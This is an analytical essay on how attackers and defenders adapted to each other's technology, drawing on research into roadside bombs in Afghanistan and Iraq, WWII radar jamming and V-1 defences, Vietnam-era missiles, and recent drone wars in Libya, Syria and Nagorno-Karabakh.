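The Pentagon set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006 to oversee its efforts against roadside bombs. Its tasks were to defeat the device, attack the network of people who financed, built and planted it, and train the troops. Nobody expected JIEDDO to eliminate IEDs, but Thomas Metz, one of its directors, wanted to make them so costly and risky to use that the enemy "would move on to something else". JIEDDO put speed before price, and a later director, Michael Barbero, told Wyoming Public Media (2011) that it hadn't been created to go through a three- or four-year acquisition process. Its budget that year was $2.8 billion.

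Early in the Afghan war, JIEDDO spent $2.3 billion on a jammer that blocked certain radio triggers. According to *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018), insurgents switched to another trigger that cost about the same. Jammers did not work against bombs set off by a vehicle's weight, so the coalition pushed rollers ahead of its vehicles to take the blast. The insurgents responded with the offset charge, which exploded under the vehicle behind the roller. This exchange took place between 2006 and 2007.

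The Taliban also adapted to armour and metal detectors. Canadian troops' vehicles resisted the Taliban's usual bombs until the Taliban noticed and used larger charges. When the coalition deployed metal detectors in large numbers, the Taliban made bombs with little or no metal, and in 2010 the coalition sent radar to detect them.

In most of these cases the countermeasure seems to have worked at first, and the insurgents then got round it at little or no cost. The coalition couldn't discard a countermeasure once this had happened, because a convoy without jammers, for example, would have been open to radio triggers again. Its costs therefore accumulated, while the insurgents replaced one cheap design with another. An evaded countermeasure may still have been worth having if the insurgents' second choice was less reliable or more dangerous for them to use, but that benefit is hard to see in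 any statistics.

The British Army went through a slower version of this in Northern Ireland. The Provisional IRA began using radio-controlled bombs in the early 1970s, the army jammed them, and the two sides were still changing triggers and jammers two decades later. Some components barely changed. Trebbi and colleagues mention a cheap commercial timer that the IRA used for decades. Afghan insurgents may have adapted faster partly because armed groups copy each other, so they didn't have to invent everything themselves. The IRA passed bomb-making information to groups in Colombia, Spain and the Palestinian territories, and insurgents in southern Thailand later borrowed designs from Iraq.

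*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a RAND study by Jackson, Chalk and colleagues for the US Department of Homeland Security, examines how the IRA, Palestinian groups, the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka and Jemaah Islamiyah in South-East Asia responded to defences ranging from surveillance and jamming to blast walls and forensic science. Jackson and colleagues found that groups change how they operate, change their own technology, avoid the defence, or attack it. The Afghan examples are nearly all changes of technology. Avoidance is harder to count. If insurgents bomb a police pickup truck instead of an armoured convoy, the armour has protected the convoy, but the war is no less deadly.

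### Whether Afghan bombs became less effective

Trebbi and colleagues obtained declassified American military records of 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan between January 2006 and November 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 events, soldiers or police found and cleared a planted bomb in 43,420, and they discovered a store of bombs or materials in 14,578. The records give the location to within several metres, the time to within an hour, and, for explosions, the type of force attacked and the worst harm done.

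They used these records to check whether each bomb exploded or somebody cleared it first, and whether each explosion killed or wounded anyone. They compared bombs in the same area and at the same time of year, so a shift of the war from one province to another shouldn't distort the trend.

If countermeasures had been improving faster than attackers adapted, bombs should have become less likely to explode, and explosions less likely to cause casualties. Neither happened. The chance that a bomb exploded showed no significant trend in a simple linear model. In a logit model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, it rose slightly, by the equivalent of going from 37 per cent in 2006 to 40 per cent in 2014. For coalition troops, the chance that an explosion caused casualties also rose slightly, by the equivalent of going from 30 to 32.5 per cent, but this rise was not statistically significant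 in the main model and only borderline significant in another.

The raw figures look much worse than this, with about three in four explosions causing casualties in the later years. Most of that increase came from a change in who was hit, so the raw figures overstate any improvement in the bombs. As coalition troops withdrew from the fighting, Afghan forces took their place on the roads, often in ordinary pickup trucks. Explosions that hit Afghan soldiers caused casualties about half the time when the soldiers had coalition support, and closer to three-quarters of the time when they didn't.

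Roadside bombs became more harmful over time to the less protected forces in Afghanistan. The records rank explosions from ineffective, through vehicle damage, to wounds and deaths. The *Appendix for Insurgent Learning*, which accompanies the published article, reports how the odds of a worse result changed each year, after allowing for American spending on Afghan equipment. Converted into percentages, those odds rose by about 21 per cent a year for the Afghan police and 18 per cent for unsupported Afghan soldiers. For coalition troops the estimated rise is about 5 per cent a year, but it could easily be zero. Afghan soldiers with coalition support did better over time, but this improvement disappears in a different version of the test. Trebbi and colleagues also suspect that these soldiers were being sent on safer missions by the end.

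Trebbi and colleagues conclude that the insurgents learned fast enough to cancel out the new equipment. The line would also be flat if the equipment had never worked. They think this highly unlikely, given histories like that of the Canadian vehicles, but admit that they can't rule it out with their data. They spent more than two years trying to get data on countermeasures declassified, but the military decided it was too sensitive. They therefore know when and where the bombs went off, but not which units had jammers, rollers or better armour at the time.

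With that information, a researcher could check whether each new device helped for a few months and then stopped helping. Muthukrishnan (2019), in *Insurgent_Learning_Capstone*, a student project at the University of Chicago, reports that every new approach briefly raised the share of bombs cleared before the gain faded. A student project is weak evidence for an important claim, but a cycle of adaptation would produce this pattern, while equipment that had never worked would not.

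Seasonal changes in the bombs' effectiveness suggest that skilled people mattered. The bombs became less effective in winter, when nearly all full-time insurgent fighters left for Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the best bomb-makers and the specialists who planted the devices. The equipment on both sides was presumably much the same in January as in the previous October.

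The records may also omit jammed bombs that nobody found, which makes defences harder to judge. Like interception rates, both measures leave out the number of attacks, so they would not reflect the benefit of a defence that led insurgents to plant fewer bombs.

### What $80 billion bought

A flat casualty rate can still mean that countermeasures worked, if the rate would otherwise have risen. To estimate how much it would have risen, Trebbi and colleagues used the Afghan police, whose equipment hardly changed, as a comparison. They assumed that without investment in countermeasures, coalition casualty rates would have climbed as fast as those of the police. On that assumption, the countermeasures prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties.

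They put the cost at $80 billion or more, so each of those 849 attacks cost about $94 million to avert. They valued a soldier's life at $10 million, in line with the upper end of earlier estimates. If each attack would have harmed one soldier, the benefit comes to about $8.5 billion, or roughly 10 per cent of the money spent. They thought 1.5 soldiers per attack was more realistic, which raises the benefit to about 15 per cent of the money spent.

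Trebbi and colleagues emphasise that these figures are conjectures, which could be too high or too low. The calculation treats every casualty as a death, although most soldiers hurt by IEDs survived. The police are also a doubtful stand-in for coalition troops. They took on more of the fighting as foreign forces withdrew, so their casualty rate may have risen partly because their work became more dangerous. If the Taliban built larger bombs to defeat the coalition's armoured vehicles, those bombs would have been devastating against police pickup trucks. The police casualty rate would then overstate how deadly bombs would have become if the coalition had never bought the armour.

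The $80 billion figure is close to the sum of the $50 billion programme for mine-resistant vehicles and JIEDDO-era research spending of about $4 billion a year. Much of that equipment also went to Iraq. If the total includes the equipment sent there, the estimate compares lives saved in Afghanistan alone with spending on both wars. The estimate also leaves out any bombs that insurgents decided not to plant, and the value of being able to use a road at all.

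Even so, the spending would break even on lives saved only if the return were about seven times the higher estimate. Some of the corrections are large, but they don't all point in the same direction. Trebbi and colleagues' 2020 version, published in the *Journal of Political Institutions and Political Economy*, adds a formal model in which both sides invest in new technology and adapt to each other.

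### Why Iraq looks different

Shell assesses the equipment more favourably. He reports that the share of bombs found and cleared rose in both wars, from 40 per cent in the earliest months to 60 per cent by the end of 2011. In Iraq, the number of attacks per casualty rose from five to 20, which he credits to armour, jammers and other protection. At first sight, this fourfold improvement is hard to reconcile with a flat trend.

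Part of the disagreement comes from when the counting starts. Trebbi and colleagues begin in 2006, more than four years into the Afghan war. In about 61 per cent of the events in their data, someone cleared a bomb or found a store of materials before anything exploded, and this share hardly changed over time. Shell's figure for 2011 is almost the same. The simplest explanation that fits both accounts is that the clearance rate rose early to about 60 per cent and stayed there while both sides kept adapting. The match isn't exact, because Shell may not count stores of materials, and without them the share in Trebbi and colleagues' data falls to about 54 per cent.

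The two accounts conflict much less than they seem to, because the larger difference is between the two countries. Shell's fourfold improvement is for Iraq, which Trebbi and colleagues didn't study. For Afghanistan he reports the opposite, a fall from 14 attacks per casualty to 11 by 2010, which agrees with Trebbi and colleagues' finding that the bombs weren't losing their effect.

Shell still thinks the IED won, largely because of its price. A $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle. If it took five attacks to cause one casualty, an insurgent group spent about $1,300 on bombs per casualty. If it took 20, the group spent $5,300, still only about a hundredth of the price of the vehicle. The bombs also became cheaper during the wars, while armour, jammers and detectors became more expensive. He counts the changes in American behaviour as part of the damage. Troops who were supposed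 to protect the population drove huge vehicles at high speed or ploughed through farmers' fields to avoid the roads.

IED casualties in Iraq fell sharply in 2007 and 2008, while coalition troop numbers were still high. The four main possible causes overlapped in time: better equipment, raids on bomb-making networks, the surge of American troops, and the Sunni Awakening, in which tribesmen who had fought or tolerated the insurgency began working with American forces.

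The number of casualties depends on the number of attacks and the casualties caused by each attack. Armour and jammers mainly reduce the casualties per attack, but the turning point came in the total number of IED attacks, which began to fall steeply in June 2007. Better armour is a poor explanation for insurgents planting fewer bombs, especially when each bomb cost so little. If anything, an attacker who needs four times as many bombs to cause a casualty might plant more of them. Equipment probably saved many lives in Iraq without causing that decline in attacks.

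The raids are more likely to have helped. Over the 18 months of the surge and the Awakening, JIEDDO helped units trace bomb-makers through fingerprints and other evidence on the devices, and operations it supported killed or captured 691 people whom the military classed as "high-value terrorists". Removing experienced bomb-makers could reduce both the number of attacks and the harm each one did. Afghan bombs were weaker in the winter months, which makes this more plausible. But the operations relied on intelligence, which is easier to get when the local population has changed sides. Shell himself says the effect of the raids is hard to separate from that of the surge and the Awakening.

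The United States began raising its troop numbers in Iraq by about 15 per cent six months before attacks started to fall. Extra troops can guard more roads, but they also provide more targets. When the United States sent more troops to Afghanistan and had them patrol on foot among the population, IED casualties rose. The coalition had by then brought its mine-resistant vehicles, jammers and experience from Iraq, but it could not reproduce the Awakening in Afghanistan.

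That comparison supports Shell's view that the coalition did no better against the IED than against the insurgency as a whole. But it covers only two countries, which differed in terrain, enemies and mix of bombs, so it can't show that the Awakening would have succeeded without the surge to protect the tribesmen who joined it. Local cooperation most likely made the other three measures much more effective. Afghanistan's later improvement isn't evidence that any of the defences worked. Coalition casualties fell from 2012 because Afghan forces had taken the lead, and IED attacks on those forces rose by 124 per cent that year.

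### The "Red Queen" curve

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) ignored the equipment and looked only at the dates of attacks. Their paper, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, casts the insurgents as the Red Queen and the coalition as a slower "Blue King". The Red Queen comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place, and biologists use her name for races in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. JIEDDO helped to fund the work. In July 2011, Johnson and colleagues published a version in *Science* that also covered terrorist groups worldwide.

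They took each province separately and listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier. The gaps between these days tended to shrink according to a power law:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(1) is the gap between the first two fatal days, T(n) is the nth gap, and b measures how quickly the attacks speed up. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same and neither side is gaining an advantage. If b is positive, fatal days come more and more often. A similar "progress curve" describes how factory workers get faster with practice.

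Johnson and colleagues also found that b could be estimated from the first gap alone, using a line fitted to the Afghan provinces:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ T(1) − 1.25

For a province where the first two fatal days were 100 days apart, this gives a b of 0.57, so the tenth gap should be about 27 days and the hundredth about seven. If the first gap was 30 days, b is only 0.09, and the hundredth gap should still be 19 days. Provinces that started out quieter should therefore end up more violent.

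To explain the curve, they modelled the insurgents' lead over the coalition as a walk decided by coin tosses, one step forward for heads and one step back for tails. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start is proportional to the square root of n. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, b is 0.5, close to the middle of the values they observed. The lead and b both stay near zero if the coalition answers every move at once, and b rises to one if it doesn't answer at all. About half of all walks should favour the coalition, which would explain why roughly half of the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse.

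Some of their results are encouraging for the defence. In Iraq the gaps began to lengthen around the time of the surge. In Afghanistan, as the number of attacks rose, they came somewhat later than predicted, which the researchers took as a sign that the coalition was getting better at disrupting attacks. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports their finding that insurgents gained an advantage more slowly with IEDs than with other methods, so JIEDDO's efforts may have achieved more than the flat Afghan rates suggest.

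The link between b and the first gap is less impressive than it looks, though. The formula implies that every province, however long its first gap, should have a gap of about 24 days at around the twelfth or thirteenth fatal day. Roughly the same pattern would appear if the provinces were fairly similar and the first gap was mostly luck, because a province with an unusually long first gap would seem to speed up sharply and one with a short first gap would seem to change little. Johnson and colleagues also took b and T(1) from the same fitted curve for each province, and in such a fit an error that raises one tends to raise the other. The method therefore probably produces some of the relationship.

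Political scientists objected to the data. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) pointed out that the study covered about 440 fatal IED attacks in Afghanistan, while the coalition's internal records listed at least 21,000 IEDs that had exploded or been discovered. For Iraq the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. A curve drawn from 2 per cent of the bombs can't show whether insurgents were planting more bombs or better ones. Johnson and colleagues had left out non-fatal attacks because these happened almost every day and so produced no curve. The study also didn't account for civilians, whose support much of the war was fought over, or for attacks on Afghan and Iraqi forces.

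It also isn't clear that attacks speed up because of a race between the two sides. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) found a similar acceleration in 910 groups around the world between 1968 and 2008. The median gap between attacks fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by the twelfth and 21 by the twenty-fifth. They attribute this to recruitment. An attack attracts new members, who form more cells that plan attacks in parallel, so the group attacks more often even if no cell gets faster or more skilful. When they tested this against estimates of group size, larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks, but their individual attacks were no deadlier.

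If Clauset and Gleditsch are right, shorter intervals between attacks are weak evidence of who is winning the technical contest, and defenders would gain more from limiting recruitment than from better jammers. Their explanation fits Iraq, where the number of attacks fell once many potential recruits had changed sides. It is also compatible with the work of Trebbi and colleagues, who measured how well each bomb worked, not how many there were.

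The recruitment explanation depends on every attack needing people to plan and carry it out. In the published version, *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (2012), Clauset and Gleditsch expected this to remain true even for cyber attacks unless general artificial intelligence advanced. Autonomous drones reduce the need for people, because one person can launch several and none needs a pilot. People still have to build the drones, write their software and bring them within range. These people would matter more than any single bomb-maker did in Iraq, but many of them could work in factories and offices far from the front, beyond the reach of raids like JIEDDO's.

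## Radar, jamming and missiles from 1940 to 1999

Unlike Trebbi and colleagues, historians of air warfare often know the week, or even the night, when one side first used a new device, so they can compare losses before and after. They can also see how long the advantage lasted.

### Radio beams and foil strips

In the summer of 1940, German bombers found British cities in the dark by following a radio beam until it crossed a second beam over the target. British scientists worked this out in June, and by September the Royal Air Force was jamming the beams. The Germans then gave a more accurate system to a specialist unit, which dropped incendiaries to mark the target for the other bombers. In November this unit led the raid that burned the centre of Coventry. British jammers failed that night because engineers had got a detail of the signal slightly wrong, a mistake they corrected within weeks.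 When a third system came into wider use early in 1941, the British could jam it almost at once.

The British lag had shrunk from about three months to almost nothing, and jamming transmitters cost far less than bombers. The advantage lasted until May 1941, when Germany moved most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. But jamming didn't shoot down bombers, so a crew that lost the beam could drop its bombs somewhere else, sometimes on another part of the same city, and come back the next night. The raids of that winter and spring killed more than 40,000 people.

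By 1943 the RAF was the attacker, and German controllers on the ground used radar to steer each night fighter towards a single bomber. On the night of 24 July, British crews approaching Hamburg threw out bundles of foil strips, each of which gave a radar echo like a bomber's. One controller radioed that there were "too many hostiles". According to the History Learning Site, the RAF could have expected to lose 6 per cent of its bombers but lost only 12 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. A crew flying a standard tour of 30 raids would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving at the lower rate and 16 per cent at the higher one.

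The Germans recovered by relying less on radar. They let fighters roam freely over the target and look for bombers against the light of fires, searchlights and parachute flares. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, quotes a radar operator who said radar played no part when his crew shot down two bombers over Berlin this way. His crew had been reluctant to try the new method, and he thought a less experienced crew would have been more willing.

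On 31 August the RAF sent 622 aircraft to Berlin and lost 47 of them, or 7.6 per cent. It lost 6.3 per cent on the next Berlin raid, three nights later, and its commander, Arthur Harris, then put off further attacks on the city until winter. Germany had therefore taken less than six weeks to adapt to the radar-jamming foil. Britain had held the foil back for more than a year because it feared Germany would copy it.

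The comparison exaggerates the recovery, because Berlin is much further into Germany than Hamburg and fighters had longer to find the bombers. Foil also still gave some protection, since bombers that strayed from the main stream suffered most. But Norman Bottomley, Britain's deputy chief of the air staff, warned that if German fighter strength grew, Harris would be "unable to maintain the night offensive" however well the jamming worked. He wanted the bombers to attack aircraft factories instead.

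### The flying bomb

The V-1 flying bomb, which Germany began launching at London on 13 June 1944, had no pilot and no radio link to jam. It flew a preset course at 340 to 400 miles an hour and, like a drone on a stored route, couldn't choose a target or dodge. Allied aircraft bombed its launch sites and depots. Fighters patrolled over the Channel and southern England, backed by a belt of anti-aircraft guns and a barrage of balloons trailing steel cables.

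At first, the guns destroyed fewer than 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged, according to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. The bombs flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for light guns and too low for crews to swing the heavy ones round fast enough. Gunners also had to stop firing whenever a fighter chased a bomb into their area. In *The Flying Bomb*, part of the British official history, Basil Collier says the army had first placed the guns' radars in folds of the hills to protect them from German jamming. The Germans did not jam them, but echoes from the hills confused the radars.

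On 13 July Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defences, decided to move all the guns to the coast and keep fighters out of their way. He didn't ask his superiors, who disapproved when they found out. One commander suggested trying the idea on a short stretch of coast first, but Hill thought there was no time. The move involved 23,000 people and 60,000 tons of stores, and the heavy guns were ready within four days.

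The new positions gave the radars a clear view over the sea. They also made it safer to use the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell when it comes near its target, because shells that missed would no longer fall on towns. Better American radars arrived in large numbers, together with predictors, the machines that calculated where to aim. Before the move, the guns destroyed about one in ten of the bombs they engaged. In the following weeks the share rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 per cent. Alexander's figures for the whole campaign show the effect on London:

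| Phase | Launched | Seen by the defences | Guns' kills, as share of those seen | All kills, as share of those seen | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 9% | 42% | 1,270 |
| 15 July to 5 September | 4,656 | 3,791 | 32% | 59% | 1,070 |
| Launched from aircraft, September to January | 1,200 | 638 | 52% | 63% | 66 |
| Long-range version, March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 70% | 73% | 13 |

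The number of bombs reaching London fell from about 38 a day in the first phase to 21 in the second. Better shooting explains less than half of this drop. The share of launched bombs that reached the city fell by a fifth, from 29 to 23 per cent, while the number launched each day fell by a third. The guns had their best results in the last days of August, when the German launching units in France were already retreating.

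The British reached that level of success about eleven weeks after the first V-1 and six weeks after the move to the coast. The lag looks short only because much of the work came before the first attack. The British had known about the weapon since 1943, and the gunners had been waiting for the new American radar since February.

Germany had no quick way to redesign the V-1, although it tried several changes. Some bombs carried wing cutters to sever balloon cables. Others were launched from bombers, which allowed attacks from unexpected directions. On 24 December about 50 bombers flew round the main defences and fired at Manchester. The defences didn't shoot down any of the 30 bombs that crossed the coast, but only one hit the city. Air launching made the V-1 even less accurate, and Germany lost 77 of the launching aircraft during the campaign. The defenders kept their advantage until the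 end of the war, partly because Allied armies captured the French launch sites. By then Germany was also firing the V-2, a ballistic missile that no gun could stop. It had been developing the V-2 for years, so the rocket wasn't a response to the guns.

Werrell's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (1985) summarises a wartime British study which found that the Allies lost £3.80 for every pound Germany spent on the V-1. Damage and lost production accounted for £1.46, bombing V-1 targets for £1.88, fighters for 30 pence, and static defences for 16 pence. The fighters and static defences therefore cost less than half as much as the V-1s, and it was the bombing of launch sites and factories that made the defence expensive. Collier thinks this bombing achieved far too little for the effort, though attacks on storage depots did better than the rest. Werrell reports that launches fell by half after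 heavy raids in early August. The Allies could afford the expense, while Germany badly needed the resources for other weapons.

### Missiles over North Vietnam

North Vietnam first shot down an American aircraft with a surface-to-air missile on 24 July 1965. Its Soviet-made system used radar to track both the aircraft and the missile, and a computer on the ground sent the missile steering commands. *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, a US Air Force history by Nalty, describes several American responses. Warning receivers alerted pilots to an incoming missile so that they could turn or dive more sharply than it could. Specially equipped aircraft hunted the radars, some using missiles that homed in on the radar signal. From the autumn of 1966, bombers carried jamming pods under their wings.

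The number of missiles North Vietnam fired for each aircraft it brought down rose for most of the war. The figures below come from American counts and include two averages, for the periods before and after the pods came into use, that Nalty quotes from a Stanford University specialist.

| Period | Missiles per aircraft downed | American countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 | Radar-hunting aircraft arrived late in the year |
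| Before autumn 1966 | 35 | Warning receivers and radar hunting |
| After autumn 1966 | 60 | Jamming pods |
| 1968 | 107 | Jamming of the missile's own tracking signal |
| 1972 | 87 | Newer pods and large clouds of foil |

The trial of the pods gave some direct evidence that they worked. On one raid in October 1966, two of the four aircraft in a flight had no working pod. Both met intense fire from radar-controlled guns, and a missile narrowly missed one of them. The two with pods switched on met only light to moderate fire. Nalty also reports that losses in the same region were four times as high without pods as with them, but he considers this comparison far from conclusive because the targets, the weather and the experience of both sides had also changed.

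The Americans had taken about 14 months to get from the first loss to a successful trial, and the pods became standard early in 1967. That November, North Vietnam shot down eight aircraft with missiles in four days. Some of its radars were transmitting just outside the frequencies that the pods jammed. Operators had also learned to aim at the source of the jamming and work out its distance by comparing bearings from separate sites. American bombers had made this easier by flying close together to concentrate their bombs. The Americans spread the formations out and adjusted the pods, and in December they began jamming the signal ground crews used to track the missile. Over the next four months, North Vietnam fired more than 400 missiles at radar-hunting aircraft and hit three aircraft, two of which were jamming the wrong signal.

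North Vietnam made up for the falling hit rate by firing more missiles. According to the blog post *"Dance with death" in Vietnam War* (2012), it had one missile battalion in 1965 and at least 35 in 1968, and monthly firings rose from 30 to 270. It also camouflaged its missile sites, surrounded them with guns and moved missiles between them, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *SA-2 Surface-to-Air Missile*.

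The guns were essential, because the missile couldn't hit low-flying aircraft. Pilots dived to avoid it and came within range of lighter weapons. Guns of 57 millimetres and smaller accounted for 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965. The missiles therefore helped the defence beyond the aircraft they shot down themselves. Werrell (2005), in *Archie to SAM*, thinks the defence should also be judged by the effort needed to get bombs on target, which kept growing as more aircraft had to jam radars, hunt missile sites and escort the bombers.

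On equipment alone, the defender may still have paid more. The first Phantom jet that North Vietnam shot down with a missile cost about $2 million. If it took 60 missiles to shoot down each aircraft, North Vietnam would break even only at $33,000 or less per missile. Each missile weighed over two tonnes, so it may well have cost more than that. But the Soviet Union supplied the missiles, so their cost put little pressure on North Vietnam's own budget.

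In December 1972 the Americans sent B-52 heavy bombers against Hanoi. *Patterns and Predictability* describes how 129 of them flew the same track at the same height on the first night, 30 to 60 seconds apart, and missiles brought down three. Over the first three nights, North Vietnam shot down B-52Gs on 4.9 per cent of their flights and B-52Ds on 1.6 per cent. The G model generally had weaker jamming equipment. Because both models faced the same missiles on the same nights, these figures are better evidence for jamming than a comparison between years, although the two models didn't always attack the same targets. American commanders then changed the routes and formations, and the G's loss rate over the whole 11-day campaign was 2.7 per cent.

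One American delay had little to do with technology. On the third day of the campaign, a commander ordered a search for North Vietnam's missile storage sites, and intelligence officers began finding them within 18 hours. Permission to bomb them took another 24 to 36 hours. With the delay, Werrell writes, the bombers did not hit the sites until 26 December, more than a week after the campaign began.

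### The Middle East and Serbia

American success with jamming did not carry over to the next war. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria used newer Soviet missiles and radar-guided guns that North Vietnam had lacked, and Israel's jammers were poorly suited to them. Israel lost about 100 aircraft, roughly a quarter of its combat force, in less than three weeks. Its quickest answer was to attack the missile sites on the ground. About ten days into the war, Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal and began overrunning the sites, which opened gaps for the air force.

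Nine years later, on 9 June 1982, the Israeli air force showed that it had its own answer when it attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa valley and destroyed most of them within hours. Drones flew ahead as decoys, Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them, and the Israelis used those signals to find and strike the batteries. Many batteries had stayed in the same area for about a year, which gave Israel time to study them. Syria then sent up its fighters and lost about 80 in a few days, while Israel lost almost nothing. Werrell sees the battle as a sign that surface-to-air missiles were already in decline before stealth aircraft entered combat. Israel gained more from the battle than it spent on the decoys, and kept control of the air over Lebanon for the rest of that war.

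When NATO attacked in 1999, Serbian crews kept their radars off most of the time, moved often and put out decoys. They had been able to study American methods since the Gulf War of 1991. After 78 days, NATO could confirm that it had destroyed only three of about 25 batteries of Serbia's main mobile missile. But a battery can't guide missiles with its radar off, and Serbia shot down only two piloted aircraft in some 38,000 NATO flights.

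Serbia's concealment forced NATO to keep flying jamming and radar-hunting missions until the end of the war, and to bomb mostly from above 15,000 feet, where pilots found it harder to identify vehicles. Werrell points out that modern aircraft are so expensive that even the threat of losing a few can change how an air force fights. NATO probably spent far more on this precaution than Serbia spent on hiding. Serbia's advantage lasted through the war, but NATO still bombed its bridges, power stations and factories, and Serbia withdrew from Kosovo.

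### Destroying a weapon or diverting it

When a defender shoots down a bomber, the attacker loses an aircraft and usually its crew. Jamming the bomber's navigation only disrupts one night's raid, so the defender has to succeed again the next night. Similarly, concealed missiles that keep aircraft at high altitude or make them take longer routes can protect targets, but they don't reduce the force the attacker can send next time.

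For a weapon that flies only once, jamming can be as good as destruction, provided the weapon lands somewhere harmless. A V-1 that came down in a field was as useless to Germany as one that gunfire destroyed, and the same is true today of a one-way attack drone that loses its way.

Hitting a missile doesn't guarantee that it lands harmlessly either. In June 1944, guns inside London hit many V-1s, but fewer than half exploded in the air. The rest fell on the city, and within days the army ordered the guns there to stop firing. Moving the guns to the coast therefore made each hit more valuable, as well as more frequent. An interception rate that counts every hit equally would show only the increase in frequency.

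### The limits of these comparisons

Historians tend to write about dramatic contests, and rarely about a jammer that made no difference or a new missile that nobody bothered to counter. The famous cases can show that a gain lasted only weeks or that an old defence became effective again, but not how often this happens. Most of them also come from wars in which at least one side had a large electronics industry or a powerful supplier.

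Even in a well-documented case, several things usually changed at once, so the effect of any one is hard to measure. The coastal guns had new radars, fuzes and predictors, more practice, and no fighters in their way. Werrell estimates that the proximity fuze was about five times as effective as older fuzes, while Alexander cites an estimate of seven times. Neither figure shows how much of the guns' success was due to the fuze, because the British would probably have used it sparingly if the guns had stayed inland. The uncertainty was greater in Vietnam, where one Air Force officer estimated that electronic countermeasures had cut American losses by 25 per cent and a Navy officer estimated 80 per cent.

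Some of the basic figures also differ between sources. In his 1985 book, Werrell says that the defenders of Antwerp destroyed 64 per cent of the German V-1s that threatened the port, but in his 2005 book he gives 91 per cent. Both books give 211 as the number that reached the area around the docks, so they differ in how many bombs they count as threats and as kills.

British claims about the V-1 held up fairly well. Time's *The Score for Robots* reported the official figures from September 1944, which credited fighters with 1,900 bombs and guns with 1,500. Alexander's later figures for the same period are 1,771 and 1,459. The claims from Vietnam are much further apart. Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War* gives a North Vietnamese claim of 1,046 aircraft shot down by missiles, while the United States confirmed 205. North Vietnam says it fired 5,800 missiles,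 but American counts add up to about 10,000, perhaps because several pilots reported the same missile. This works out to about six missiles per aircraft using North Vietnam's figures, 49 using American figures, and 28 using North Vietnam's count of missiles and the American count of losses. The trend within the American figures is more trustworthy than any single ratio, as long as pilots kept counting the same way. The side that owned the aircraft is usually the best source for losses, since it knows how many did not return.

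## Drones against air defences in Libya, Syria, the Caucasus and the Middle East

Serbia's missile crews in 1999 had to choose between finding NATO's aircraft and hiding from them. Pilots must likewise stay off enemy radar while they look for targets. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues call this the hider-finder competition, and in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) they argue that it applies to drones as it does to any other aircraft.

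In their theory, sensors and missiles have become so accurate since the 1960s that an aircraft or missile battery rarely survives for long once the enemy has found it. An attacker therefore needs much more than drones. It has to locate the defender's radars with scouts, use decoys to get crews to switch them on, and blind or destroy them with jammers and missiles before the drones arrive. The defender needs several types of radar and missile that share data and cover one another's gaps, and crews who know when to stay silent and when to move. Whichever side does all this better should win, even if only the other side has drones.

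If this is right, drones should suffer heavy losses against a capable defence and do well against a weak one. They should also widen the gap between strong and weak armies, because strong armies already have the scouts, jammers and trained crews.

### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Western Libya offers the best test, because the defences changed while the drones stayed much the same. In 2019 the government in Tripoli was flying Turkish drones against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had Chinese ones. Haftar also had a modern short-range air defence system from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while the government had only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. His crews shot down so many Turkish drones that the government had to stop flying them. Over the winter, Turkey sent the government missile batteries, a powerful jamming system and people to operate them. The government could then shoot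 down the Chinese drones and jam Haftar's radars, and it resumed its own drone attacks. In May 2020 Haftar's crews got around the jamming by switching off their radars and aiming with optical sensors. They brought down several more Turkish drones, but too late to save his campaign.

The government lost 22 of its 24 drones during the campaign, and Haftar lost between a third and a half of his 20 to 30. Calcara and colleagues take these losses as evidence that drones gave neither side an offensive advantage. But the government still won, and an uncrewed aircraft can be worth sending even if it seldom returns, as long as someone will pay to replace it.

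In Syria, Russian forces defended their air base at Khmeimim against repeated drone attacks. In one attack in January 2018, they shot down seven drones and took control of the rest electronically, and between 2018 and 2020 they disabled more than 150. Syrian crews with Russian-made equipment did much worse against Turkey in Idlib province in early 2020. Turkey located Syrian soldiers through their phones, jammed their radars, and struck with drones that had only a short way to fly from the border. Then the Syrians stopped using phones and sent orders on paper, which cost almost nothing, and Turkey abruptly lost its advantage.

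Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020 did most to give drones their reputation. Turkish drones of the type that had failed in Libya helped to destroy around 60 Armenian air defence systems. Most of these were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some couldn't track such small targets. Azerbaijan also converted old light aircraft to fly by remote control and used them as bait to find and strike Armenian radars, much as Israel had used decoys in the Bekaa valley. Armenia shot down only 26 drones, and at least 15 of those were loitering munitions, which would have destroyed themselves when they attacked anyway. It later brought in better missiles and jammers, which worked well but were too few and arrived too late.

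Drones also couldn't take ground. Armenia surrendered after losing the town of Shusha to about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers, who had walked for five days to reach it and attacked in fog that kept the drones away.

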